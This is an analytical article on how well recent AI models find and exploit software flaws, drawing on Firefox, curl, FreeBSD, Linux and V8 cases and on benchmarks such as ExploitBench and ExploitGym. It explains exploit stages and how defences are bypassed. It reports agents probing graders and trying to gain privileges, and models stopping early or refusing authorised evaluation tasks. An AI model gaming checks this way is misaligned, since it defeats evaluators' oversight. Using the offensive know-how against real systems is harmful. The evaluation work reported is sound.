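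Most of these bugs would not be enough by themselves to take over Firefox. Several of the examples Mozilla has published are sandbox escapes, which help only an attacker who has already used another flaw to take over the sandboxed part of the browser. The model could rewrite the code inside the sandbox to look for these escapes, as such an attacker could.

Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally under shared CVE entries, so the 271 bugs do not each have their own. Three entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla found by other means. CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare the two searches.

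Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. But the search method changed along with the model. Anthropic's team ran the earlier search over two weeks, while Mythos Preview worked inside a system that Mozilla's engineers had adapted to their own code. Mozilla credits its results to both better models and better scaffolds. It doesn't say how many reports its system rejected, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from its total.

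### How serious the unreviewed findings are

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it had thousands of findings that no human expert had reviewed. To estimate how serious they were, Carlini and colleagues compared the model's severity ratings on 198 reports with those of hired experts. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The team said that if the same held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

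A sample of 198 keeps the random error to about five percentage points either way. But the sample was not random, which matters more. Anthropic sent the findings it considered most severe to the experts first, and the evidence for the others may have been weaker.

A larger check in May gave a less favourable result. By then Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical, and people had reviewed 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model's exact rating was therefore right for at most 62.4% of the reviewed findings, compared with 89% in April.

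Anthropic's new estimate was that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical really were that severe. The claim of "thousands" may therefore still be correct, but the model's own count was more than 50% higher than this estimate. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

Maintainers have agreed with Claude's severity ratings less than the hired experts did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) examined findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, but maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers usually rate a finding when they publish a security advisory, so the comparison leaves out many findings that they had rejected or not dealt with.

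Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned how Anthropic could report 94.2% true positives when it had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and pointed out that the 94.2% applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a true positive as any real bug, including one that has already been reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The percentage is therefore a fair measure of how often the model's findings are real bugs, but it overstates how often they are new vulnerabilities that maintainers want to fix.

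Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that its own models had already reported. VulnCheck, however, took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited for review. Under Anthropic's definition, the duplicates reflect a problem with sorting the findings, which led the company to lower some of its published totals in November.

Outsiders still can't check most of the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic publishes the details of a finding once its disclosure period ends, but that can take months, and most candidate findings have not yet entered the disclosure process.

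### What happened to curl

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to secure Firefox. Few open-source projects have nearly that many people. curl, a data transfer tool used in phones, cars and televisions worldwide, relies on a small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg.

Much of the content in the first wave of AI-written reports to curl was invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that attributed a crash to a function that did not exist and included a fake record of the crash. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems.

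The false reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). In October, he wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring (*ignore the slop*, 2026). AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months.

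A good report can take longer to handle than a bad one. Someone at curl has to verify it, decide how serious it is and write a fix. If it is a vulnerability, they also have to find out when the mistake entered the code and write a public advisory. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes a period with about ten new reports a day. If each took four hours, one day's reports would take five people a full working day.

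On 26 October curl began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says curl made the change because all the main maintainers were overloaded. Over 90% of the reports in recent years had been below high severity.

Whether a reported flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on the maintainers' judgement. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent Stenberg five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three described limitations that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so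 Mythos Preview had fewer easy flaws left to find.

Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl. Such flaws had become rare there; as of May, the most recent one dated from October 2023. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* cites this discovery as a reason for joining OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. OSS Scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers who have signed up, without human review. In April Carlini and colleagues had said that they might eventually have to relax their rule that people check every report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates.

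Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers reviewed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects in an early test of the scanner. Only one was invalid. Eleven were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the other 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting to maintainers.

curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from the scanner in November, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was a serious mistake: it recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

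| Reports | Who judged them | Real bugs | Passed a stricter test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 on Firefox | Mozilla | 112 | 22 vulnerabilities | Carlini and colleagues; Ben Asher and colleagues |
| 1,752 rated high or critical, many projects | Mostly outside security firms | 1,587 | 1,094 high or critical | Anthropic |
| 97 rated high or critical, 48 projects | Penetration testers | 96 | 85 met Anthropic's reporting standard | Pogorelec |
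| 5 on curl, May | curl | 2 | 1 vulnerability | Stenberg |
| 45 on curl, November | curl | 41 | 5 vulnerabilities | Stenberg |

Severity partly explains the scanner's poor result on curl. The penetration testers saw only findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, where there is less doubt about whether a real bug threatens anyone. curl had also recently become stricter about low-severity vulnerabilities, and now treats very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Mozilla, by contrast, assumes that a suspicious memory error is exploitable, so the same bug could count as a vulnerability in one project but not the other.

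Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports to curl, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but the scanner "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Other maintainers have been more enthusiastic. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as human reports and sometimes better. Arapov especially values reports that include a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

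curl has also had a much better experience with AISLE, whose AI tools and human researchers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in its code. According to Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, no other group or individual has found as many. Stenberg credits AISLE's skilled staff as well as its accurate findings. By contrast, OSS Scanner leaves the checking to curl's maintainers, and Stenberg says they may reconsider taking part if its findings remain so trivial.

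## From a flaw to a working exploit

Maintainers can start fixing a flaw once someone shows them it is real, but an attacker with the same evidence still has to do most of the work of building an exploit. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides that work into five tiers, each giving the attacker something the previous one did not.

Researchers gave AI agents 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 runs code from every website a person visits, so Google has surrounded it with defences. Google also offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

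### Five gains on the way to control

An attacker first has to reach the faulty code. On the photo kiosk, that might only mean choosing a print with a caption. In V8, the attacker has to write web page code that makes the engine run the faulty lines. Lee and Brumley's agents nearly always managed this because they had the official fix, which shows where those lines are.

Next, the attacker has to trigger the fault. The kiosk's caption code runs all day without trouble because customers write short captions. An agent must work out which case the programmer failed to allow for, then cause it. Some flaws are easier to trigger than others. In some of the V8 flaws, the engine treats one type of data as another while running WebAssembly, a compact language for web programs. These are easier because few rules apply there and the relevant code is all in one place.

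Other V8 flaws are in the compiler, which turns JavaScript into faster machine code while the page is running. The compiler reworks the code in several passes, and a mistake may appear only if V8 compiles the function and certain passes interact. Even then, the compiler usually produces wrong instructions without crashing, so the agent gets little evidence that it is making progress.

The third gain is a primitive that works inside a confined area. Suppose the kiosk stores an order's photo count right after the caption. A caption of the right length could change that count from 3 to 3,000, and the kiosk would display 2,997 extra "photos" made from whatever comes next in its memory. The customer could now read memory on request, which is much more useful than a crash. In V8, the equivalent primitives let an attacker find an object's address, pass off forged data as an object, or read and write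 within the area where V8 keeps JavaScript's data. Building one requires detailed knowledge of how V8 arranges that data.

V8 calls this area its heap sandbox. Data inside it refers to things outside by their position in a table instead of their address in memory, so an attacker who changes the position may reach another item in the table but cannot reach arbitrary memory. The fourth step is to gain primitives outside the area, which requires a weakness in the sandbox itself. The attacker can then read and write the whole program's memory and find out where its code is.

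Finally, the attacker takes control by changing data that determines which instructions run next. Lee and Brumley check separately whether the agent can make the program jump to a chosen address and whether it can make the program carry out a chosen action. By this stage the exploit has tampered with data the program is still using, so one careless change can crash the program before the attack is finished.

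Even this is not a complete attack on Chrome, which runs V8 inside another sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. ExploitBench also uses one fixed version of V8 for each flaw, whereas a criminal would need an exploit that works on machines whose exact version and memory layout are uncertain.

Later steps are harder partly because each depends on all the earlier ones. Lee and Brumley measured effort in turns, each one round of thinking and one action. In the runs where Mythos Preview took control, it had its first primitives within about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and finished between turns 110 and 200. Lee and Brumley say each step took about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures rise much more slowly.

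Where the weaker models got stuck is better evidence. Four of the eight publicly available models seldom got further than triggering the fault. The other four built primitives inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it. Running out of turns was not usually why they failed, so more time alone would probably not have helped much.

### Why one flaw is seldom enough

When a program calls a function, it saves the address where it should continue afterwards. The classic way to take over a program is to write past the end of some nearby data and replace that address. A stack canary is a secret number that the program places between the data and the saved address. Input that runs too long overwrites the canary before it reaches the address. The program checks the canary before using the address and stops if the number has changed, so the attacker crashes the program but doesn't gain control of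 it. A canary doesn't stop an attacker who can write directly to a chosen location in memory, or one who can read the number from memory and put it back.

Address randomisation gives more protection when there are more possible addresses. Suppose the kiosk program can start at any of 65,536 places in memory, and a wrong guess usually crashes it. If each restart takes a minute, a customer who keeps guessing will need about 45 days on average, and the pharmacist will probably notice the crashes. But the parts of a program often stay at fixed distances from one another, so if a second flaw reveals one address, the customer can calculate the others and needs only one attempt.

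Another common defence, known as W^X, makes each piece of memory writable or executable, but never both, so the kiosk won't run instructions that a customer has typed in as a caption. Attackers get round this by stringing together short pieces of code that the program already contains, as someone might cut words out of a newspaper to compose an anonymous letter. Security researchers call this return-oriented programming.

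An attacker facing several of these defences usually needs several flaws. Carlini and colleagues explain that a single flaw in the Linux kernel often allows just one forbidden action, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it. Linux randomises the kernel's addresses, so an attacker who can only write to memory doesn't know where to write. With a second flaw that lets them read memory, they can find the record of a user's privileges and alter it.

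Small improvements in skill can also have large effects when an exploit has to combine several flaws. Suppose an exploit requires four flaws, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and using each one. The chance of completing the exploit is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the chance for each flaw rises to 90%, the chance of completing the exploit rises to 66%, more than ten times as high. Real flaws are not independent, since one flaw can serve two purposes, but the calculation shows how a model could go from almost never building an exploit to often building one without improving as much in any single skill.

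### The FreeBSD file server

CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited by itself, is an unusually simple case. FreeBSD servers can share files over a network through a service called NFS. When an NFS message arrived, the kernel copied part of it into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. A long enough message overwrote the stored address that told the kernel where to continue. FreeBSD's developers fixed the flaw by adding a length check.

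The vulnerable function had no canary to stop this attack, even though FreeBSD compiles its kernel with canaries. FreeBSD used a setting that adds them only to functions containing a type of array normally used for text, but the programmer had declared this space as an array of whole numbers. The FreeBSD kernel also doesn't randomise its addresses, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw to reveal one.

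Anthropic's team noticed the missing canary only by trying to exploit the flaw, and the working exploit confirmed that it was missing. To find this out by reading the code, they would have had to consider the compiler setting, the exact rule it follows and the type of one variable.

Mythos Preview still had two obstacles. The server ignored any message without a valid identifier. This identifier depended partly on when the machine had started, and guessing it could have taken up to about four billion attempts, but the model found that some servers would reveal enough information to someone who hadn't logged in to reduce this to a few guesses. The instructions for the attack were also about five times too long for the space available, so the model spread them over six messages, using the first five to prepare the kernel's memory for the last. The completed attack let the attacker log in as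 the administrator.

Carlini and colleagues say that all the exploits in their article worked on fully hardened systems with every defence enabled. That is true of FreeBSD, but less impressive than it sounds, because two of the most important defences were not available.

The flaw also threatened fewer machines than Anthropic's description suggests. According to FreeBSD (2026), it affected every supported version of the system, but only where the kernel had loaded an optional module that handles secure logins for NFS. The advisory says in one passage that the attacker does not have to log in first, but in another it describes the attacker as an authenticated user. In *rpcsec_gss*, the developer's note on the fix, markj (2026) describes the attacker as unauthenticated, as Anthropic does.

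The earlier exploit that Opus 4.6 built with human guidance appears to be the one described in Calif's *MAD Bugs*. Calif, a security company, began three days after FreeBSD published its advisory, so the model did not have to find the flaw itself. The model produced a working exploit in about eight hours and was active for roughly four of them. Calif's staff sent 44 messages. Some dealt only with the test machine or the write-up, but others corrected the model's approach.

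Mythos Preview had a harder task, since it also had to find the flaw, and it had no such help. The comparison is loose, though, because Calif's staff were not trying to find out how little guidance the model needed, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its own attempts at this exploit failed. One reader of Calif's article argued that AI had only matched what attackers were doing in the 1990s, because the exploit didn't have to get past canaries or random addresses. That's a fair description of this exploit, but Mythos Preview's work on Linux was considerably more advanced.

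### Linux from inside and outside

Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an attacker write to memory outside the intended bounds. Many could be triggered from another computer, but the model failed to turn any into a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's many layers of defence. Anthropic's team had by then scanned the kernel's code several thousand times, but these scans were searches for flaws, so we can't infer from them how many serious attempts the model made at a remote attack.

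It did much better when it started with an ordinary user's account. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws into an exploit that gave that user complete control of the machine. In one case, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second let the model read an important record, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already freed. That write is useful only if something valuable has since been placed in the same memory, so the model filled the kernel's memory with copies of a suitable record until one was in the right place.

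Wang and colleagues give several reasons why the kernel is a difficult target even for a local user. All the programs on a computer share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict. Many flaws appear only if two events happen at almost the same moment. Different kernel versions or configurations may require different attacks. A crash also leaves little information about what went wrong.

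A remote attacker has all these problems and fewer ways to solve them. A local user can run programs that influence what the kernel keeps in memory and see the results, while a remote attacker can only send messages and look at the replies. This probably explains much of the gap between Mythos Preview's local and remote results, especially since its local exploits relied on reading kernel addresses and arranging kernel memory.

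By November, Anthropic had listed at least two Linux flaws, and another in FreeBSD, that let an ordinary user take over the machine. The public entries support the claim that the model finds such flaws, but do not show how many of its attempts to exploit them failed.

### A virtual machine it could not escape

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual computers on one physical machine, and a program called a virtual machine monitor keeps them apart. A customer who broke out of their virtual computer might be able to reach other customers' data.

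Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these monitors. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in a section where the developers had turned off the language's protection. A malicious customer could use it to write out of bounds in the physical machine's memory. Carlini and colleagues say it would be easy to crash the monitor this way, but the model could not build a working exploit.

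They left the monitor unnamed because the flaw had not yet been fixed. Their description closely matches a flaw in Firecracker, an open-source monitor. Anthropic reported that flaw, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed it on the day of Anthropic's announcement. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker who already had administrator rights inside the virtual computer could crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the physical machine. Running code would require further conditions, such as a custom kernel or particular settings for saved copies of the virtual computer. The flaw was in an optional feature and affected none of Amazon's own services.

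If this is the same flaw, Mythos Preview's failure is weak evidence about the model's limits, because a skilled person would also fail if the conditions made exploitation impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ExploitGym, where nobody knows whether every flaw can lead to a working exploit.

### What people added to the browser exploits

Browsers are harder still, according to Carlini and colleagues. A browser compiles JavaScript while a page is running, so the contents of its memory keep changing, and browser makers have added defences specifically for the compiled code. Mythos Preview, working on its own, found ways to read and write memory in several browsers. It then combined them with heap spraying, which fills memory with many copies of the attacker's data so that an imprecise attack is likely to hit one.

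Researchers then began working with the model to make the attacks more serious. One resulting exploit let a malicious website read data belonging to another site, such as the victim's bank. For another, they combined the browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a further flaw in the operating system. If a victim visited the attacker's web page, the attacker could then write to the system's kernel.

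Carlini and colleagues don't say what the researchers contributed. The researchers may have supplied ideas that the model lacked, or they may only have asked it to continue towards a more damaging goal. Such a request would matter much less, since an attacker could include it in the first instruction. In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. They credit this to Mythos Preview without mentioning human help, but it's unclear whether this was one of the exploits that people had worked on.

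### Tedious defences and hard ones

Based on these cases, Carlini and colleagues expect that defences which work mainly by making an attack tedious will become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and many copies can run at once. They expect defences that form a hard barrier to remain important, and give address randomisation and W^X as examples.

The FreeBSD exploit supports the first half of this. The attack was possible despite the shortage of space, but somebody had to divide the instructions into six messages and make each part work with the others. Lee and Brumley describe a clearer case, in which Mythos Preview completed an exploit by a route that Lee and another experienced exploit writer had rejected as too complicated to carry out reliably.

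The second half is less convincing. Mythos Preview repeatedly defeated address randomisation on Linux by using another flaw to reveal the kernel's location. W^X stops an attacker from running newly written instructions, but the FreeBSD exploit used return-oriented programming, which needs only the instructions already in the kernel. With enough work, an attacker can get past either defence. Address randomisation requires the attacker to find one more flaw, so it offers less protection as models get better at finding flaws.

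ExploitGym is a broader test. In its main comparison, Wang and colleagues switched off defences such as canaries, address randomisation and the V8 heap sandbox. They then switched the standard defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs, defences off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
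| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences stopped about four out of five otherwise successful attacks, so they are still well worth having. But they were much less effective against the strongest models. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%, while GPT-5.4 kept 6% and the other models kept none.

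Some of the surviving exploits changed only part of an address, left the unknown part as it was, and guessed the few remaining digits. In the kiosk example, this might cut 65,536 possibilities to 16, so the customer would need about 15 minutes instead of 45 days. Other exploits escaped the V8 sandbox through weaknesses that researchers had already described, or worked out kernel addresses from indirect clues.

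GPT-5.4 turned a flaw in V8's compiler into an exploit that worked only with the defences off. The model began with an input that crashed a developer version of V8 but produced a harmless error message in the ordinary version. It worked out that the fault depended on the type of object involved, not on the particular value in the example. It then built a different object that made V8 read past the end of its data, and used this to read the program's memory and finally run code. When the defences were on, random memory addresses kept the model from calculating which addresses to target, and the sandboxes blocked the forged objects it relied on.

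These results can't fully separate tedious defences from hard ones. Wang and colleagues' comparison switches on a group of defences together, so it doesn't show which of them stopped an attack. Time limits also make the two hard to tell apart, because an agent that runs out of time on a tedious job gets the same score as one that faces an impossible job. In a separate run with defences off, Mythos Preview had six hours per task instead of two and was still solving new tasks near the end.

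How hard a defence is to bypass also depends on where the attacker starts. Linux used address randomisation against both local and remote attackers, but Mythos Preview got past it only from a local account. This makes the first ordinary account an attacker gets on a company's machine more valuable than it used to be. If a model can usually turn that account into full control of the machine, the company can no longer rely on the boundary between users to limit the damage from a stolen password.

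## How much better recent models are at building exploits

In 2024 a team at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a small set of disclosed flaws. The tests from 2026 use much harder targets, including browser engines and the Linux kernel. They also differ from one another in what the model is given, which defences are on and how long it may work. These differences greatly affect the results. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 18 flaws to none in one test and by 157 to 120 in another.

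### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and open-source code

Anthropic tested whether its models could turn crashes in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and Mozilla fixed the flaws behind them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

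They did not say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so its success rate is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the test as 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If Mythos Preview also had 250 attempts, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

The agent gets only the JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real browser. It has to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do. To do this, it must first look through the crashes and choose one that gives it some control over memory. Different attempts may use the same flaw, so the 181 exploits may rely on fewer than 181 flaws.

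The best later models score close to the maximum on this test. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, succeeded in 131. Opus 5 got at least halfway, by gaining control of a value inside the processor, in 87% of its attempts, compared with 90% for Mythos 5. From that point, Mythos 5 nearly always finished the exploit, while Opus 5 failed about 40% of the time. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, so its score may understate what a model of that size and price could do.

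In Anthropic's other internal test, models start from about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and must find flaws themselves. The highest of the test's five grades means the attacker can choose which instruction the program runs next. Mythos Preview reached that grade on ten targets, and earlier models never reached it. If two models were equally good, one particular model would get all ten successes about one time in a thousand.

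Nobody knows how many of the 7,000 entry points lead to a flaw that allows full control, so ten out of 7,000 is not a success rate. By September, Anthropic was using a smaller set of about 830 entry points, all with inputs already known to crash the program. The model doesn't see those inputs.

| Model | Runs that found at least a crash | Targets at the highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
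| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

The three models are equally good at finding a fault and differ only in how well they can exploit it. Luck could easily explain the difference between 17 and 13, but probably not the difference between 13 and 4.

### A browser engine with its defences on

ExploitBench, the test built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, leaves V8's defences on: the heap sandbox, randomised memory addresses and stack canaries. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, the official fix, a short description and several prebuilt copies of the engine, but no proof of concept. The agent has 300 turns. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because companies' servers run at different speeds, so a time limit would give some models far more turns than others.

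In ExploitBench, each model makes three attempts per flaw, and a step counts if any attempt reaches it. Automatic checks determine whether a step was reached, so an agent can't succeed by claiming a primitive it doesn't have. For example, to test whether an exploit can read any location in memory, the grader writes a random number at a random location, runs the exploit to read it, and checks whether the values match. It does this three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit must pass every time.

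To prove code execution, the exploit must give the running program a random new name. JavaScript has no command for this, so only an attacker running their own instructions can do it. Lee and Brumley also removed the functions that would let an agent read the grader's secrets from disk. These precautions were necessary because, in the main runs, agents submitted 429 programs containing a fixed memory address they had guessed or seen earlier. None of those programs earned credit. In 19 other cases, agents looked for information about the grader or tried to give themselves more privileges.

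Lee and Brumley ran the test in three ways. In the primary arm, every model worked in the same plain scaffold without help. In the coaching arm, the scaffold sent the agent a message if it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns or tried to stop early. In a third arm, they tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex.

The primary arm gave these results for Mythos Preview and the three strongest public models:

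| Step reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the fault | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Built primitives inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Built primitives outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead grows at each step of building an exploit. It triggered 1.4 times as many faults as GPT-5.5, but the biggest difference was in escaping the heap sandbox. After building primitives inside the sandbox, Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 of 35 flaws. The eight public models together built such primitives 54 times and escaped twice.

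Mythos Preview also succeeded on more kinds of flaw than public models, which did best on WebAssembly and rarely even crashed V8 through its compiler. Mythos Preview ran its own code through both WebAssembly and the compiler. On a typical flaw that it solved, two of its three attempts succeeded.

Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Its 123 attempts cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited, including failed attempts. That is far below Google's $10,000 reward, but to earn the reward, an exploit has to work on the version of V8 that Google has deployed.

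Coaching had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs. Mythos Preview built 16 full exploits instead of 18. With Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, the only time a public model did so in the paper. Codex also cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10.

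*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the test, gives different totals. It credits Mythos Preview with 21 flaws because it counts success in either the primary or the coaching arm. The model must therefore have solved 13 flaws in both arms, five only in the primary arm and three only with coaching. This suggests that luck decides many of the harder cases, and that the drop from 18 to 16 is weak evidence about the effect of coaching.

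The counts for GPT-5.5 also differ. Cheng and colleagues agree with the paper that only Mythos Preview achieved code execution in either of those two arms. They add that one other model on the public scoreboard had done so for 2 of the 41 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. They don't name the model, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.5 with Codex, the only such pairing in the paper. The paper lists just one success for that pairing. It appeared a week before Anthropic's article, so the second success may come from a later run, but neither document explains the difference.

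### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers far more software, but its main comparison is run with the defences off, which makes it easier in that respect. Agents start with an input that triggers the flaw and get one two-hour attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the agent uses the intended flaw to read the secret.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Secrets read through any flaw |
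|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, but only 1.3 times as many as GPT-5.5, which went on sale 16 days after Mythos Preview's announcement. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as Mythos Preview. The two models also had different strengths within each category. They solved 91 of the same tasks, so an attacker with access to both could have solved 186, 29 more than with Mythos Preview alone.

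Switching the defences on widened Mythos Preview's overall lead from 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold, although GPT-5.5 remained ahead on the kernel. On V8, Mythos Preview led by 17 to 3, which is much closer to the ExploitBench result. The two tests' results for these models seem to differ mainly because ExploitBench leaves the defences on, while the other test turns them off in its main comparison.

The last column of the table counts every secret an agent read, whichever flaw it used. By that count, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 226 against 210. Wang and colleagues found that agents that used a different flaw had usually noticed a more useful one nearby while studying the supplied flaw. More rarely, an agent decided that the supplied flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the program for another, in a few cases by fuzzing.

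The rule about the intended flaw keeps the comparison fair, because many of the programs are old versions with well-known vulnerabilities, and an agent that breaks in through another flaw may simply have remembered it. The rule also means that the results show what a maintainer would want to know, whether this particular flaw is dangerous. If the agent didn't remember the other flaw, using it is arguably more impressive, since nobody told the agent it existed.

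For most models, Wang and colleagues had two AI judges decide which flaw an exploit used and asked a person to settle disagreements, but a Claude model alone judged the runs by Anthropic's models. When checked against human experts, the Claude judge was right in 56 of 58 cases. Both times it was wrong, it had accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw, and the check included 28 such exploits. With an error rate of 2 in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to affect the ranking.

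The models may also have had different instructions. Cheng and colleagues say the instructions were the same, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an additional file of guidance. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and neither account describes the file's contents.

A model can have the skill to build an exploit and still score low, because it sometimes stops early or refuses the task. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks, because it often concluded that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though OpenAI had switched off its external filters.

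The measured gap between the models also depends on the time limit. In the six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks near the end. Even in the two-hour test, Mythos Preview took 55 minutes on average to produce a successful exploit. A much shorter limit would therefore have made the two models look more alike.

### Stealing from smart contracts

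A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to rules in its code. If the rules contain a mistake, a stranger may be able to withdraw other people's money. These mistakes are mostly logic flaws, but here an exploit is easy to check automatically, because it works if the attacker ends up with money that should have stayed in the contract.

Anthropic built SCONE-bench with its research fellows and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The original set had 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The agent receives a contract's code and has to find the flaw and exploit it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The score is the value of the simulated theft at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

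To test Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts from thefts reported after 1 January 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Only Mythos Preview exploited the Makina contract, and Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit.

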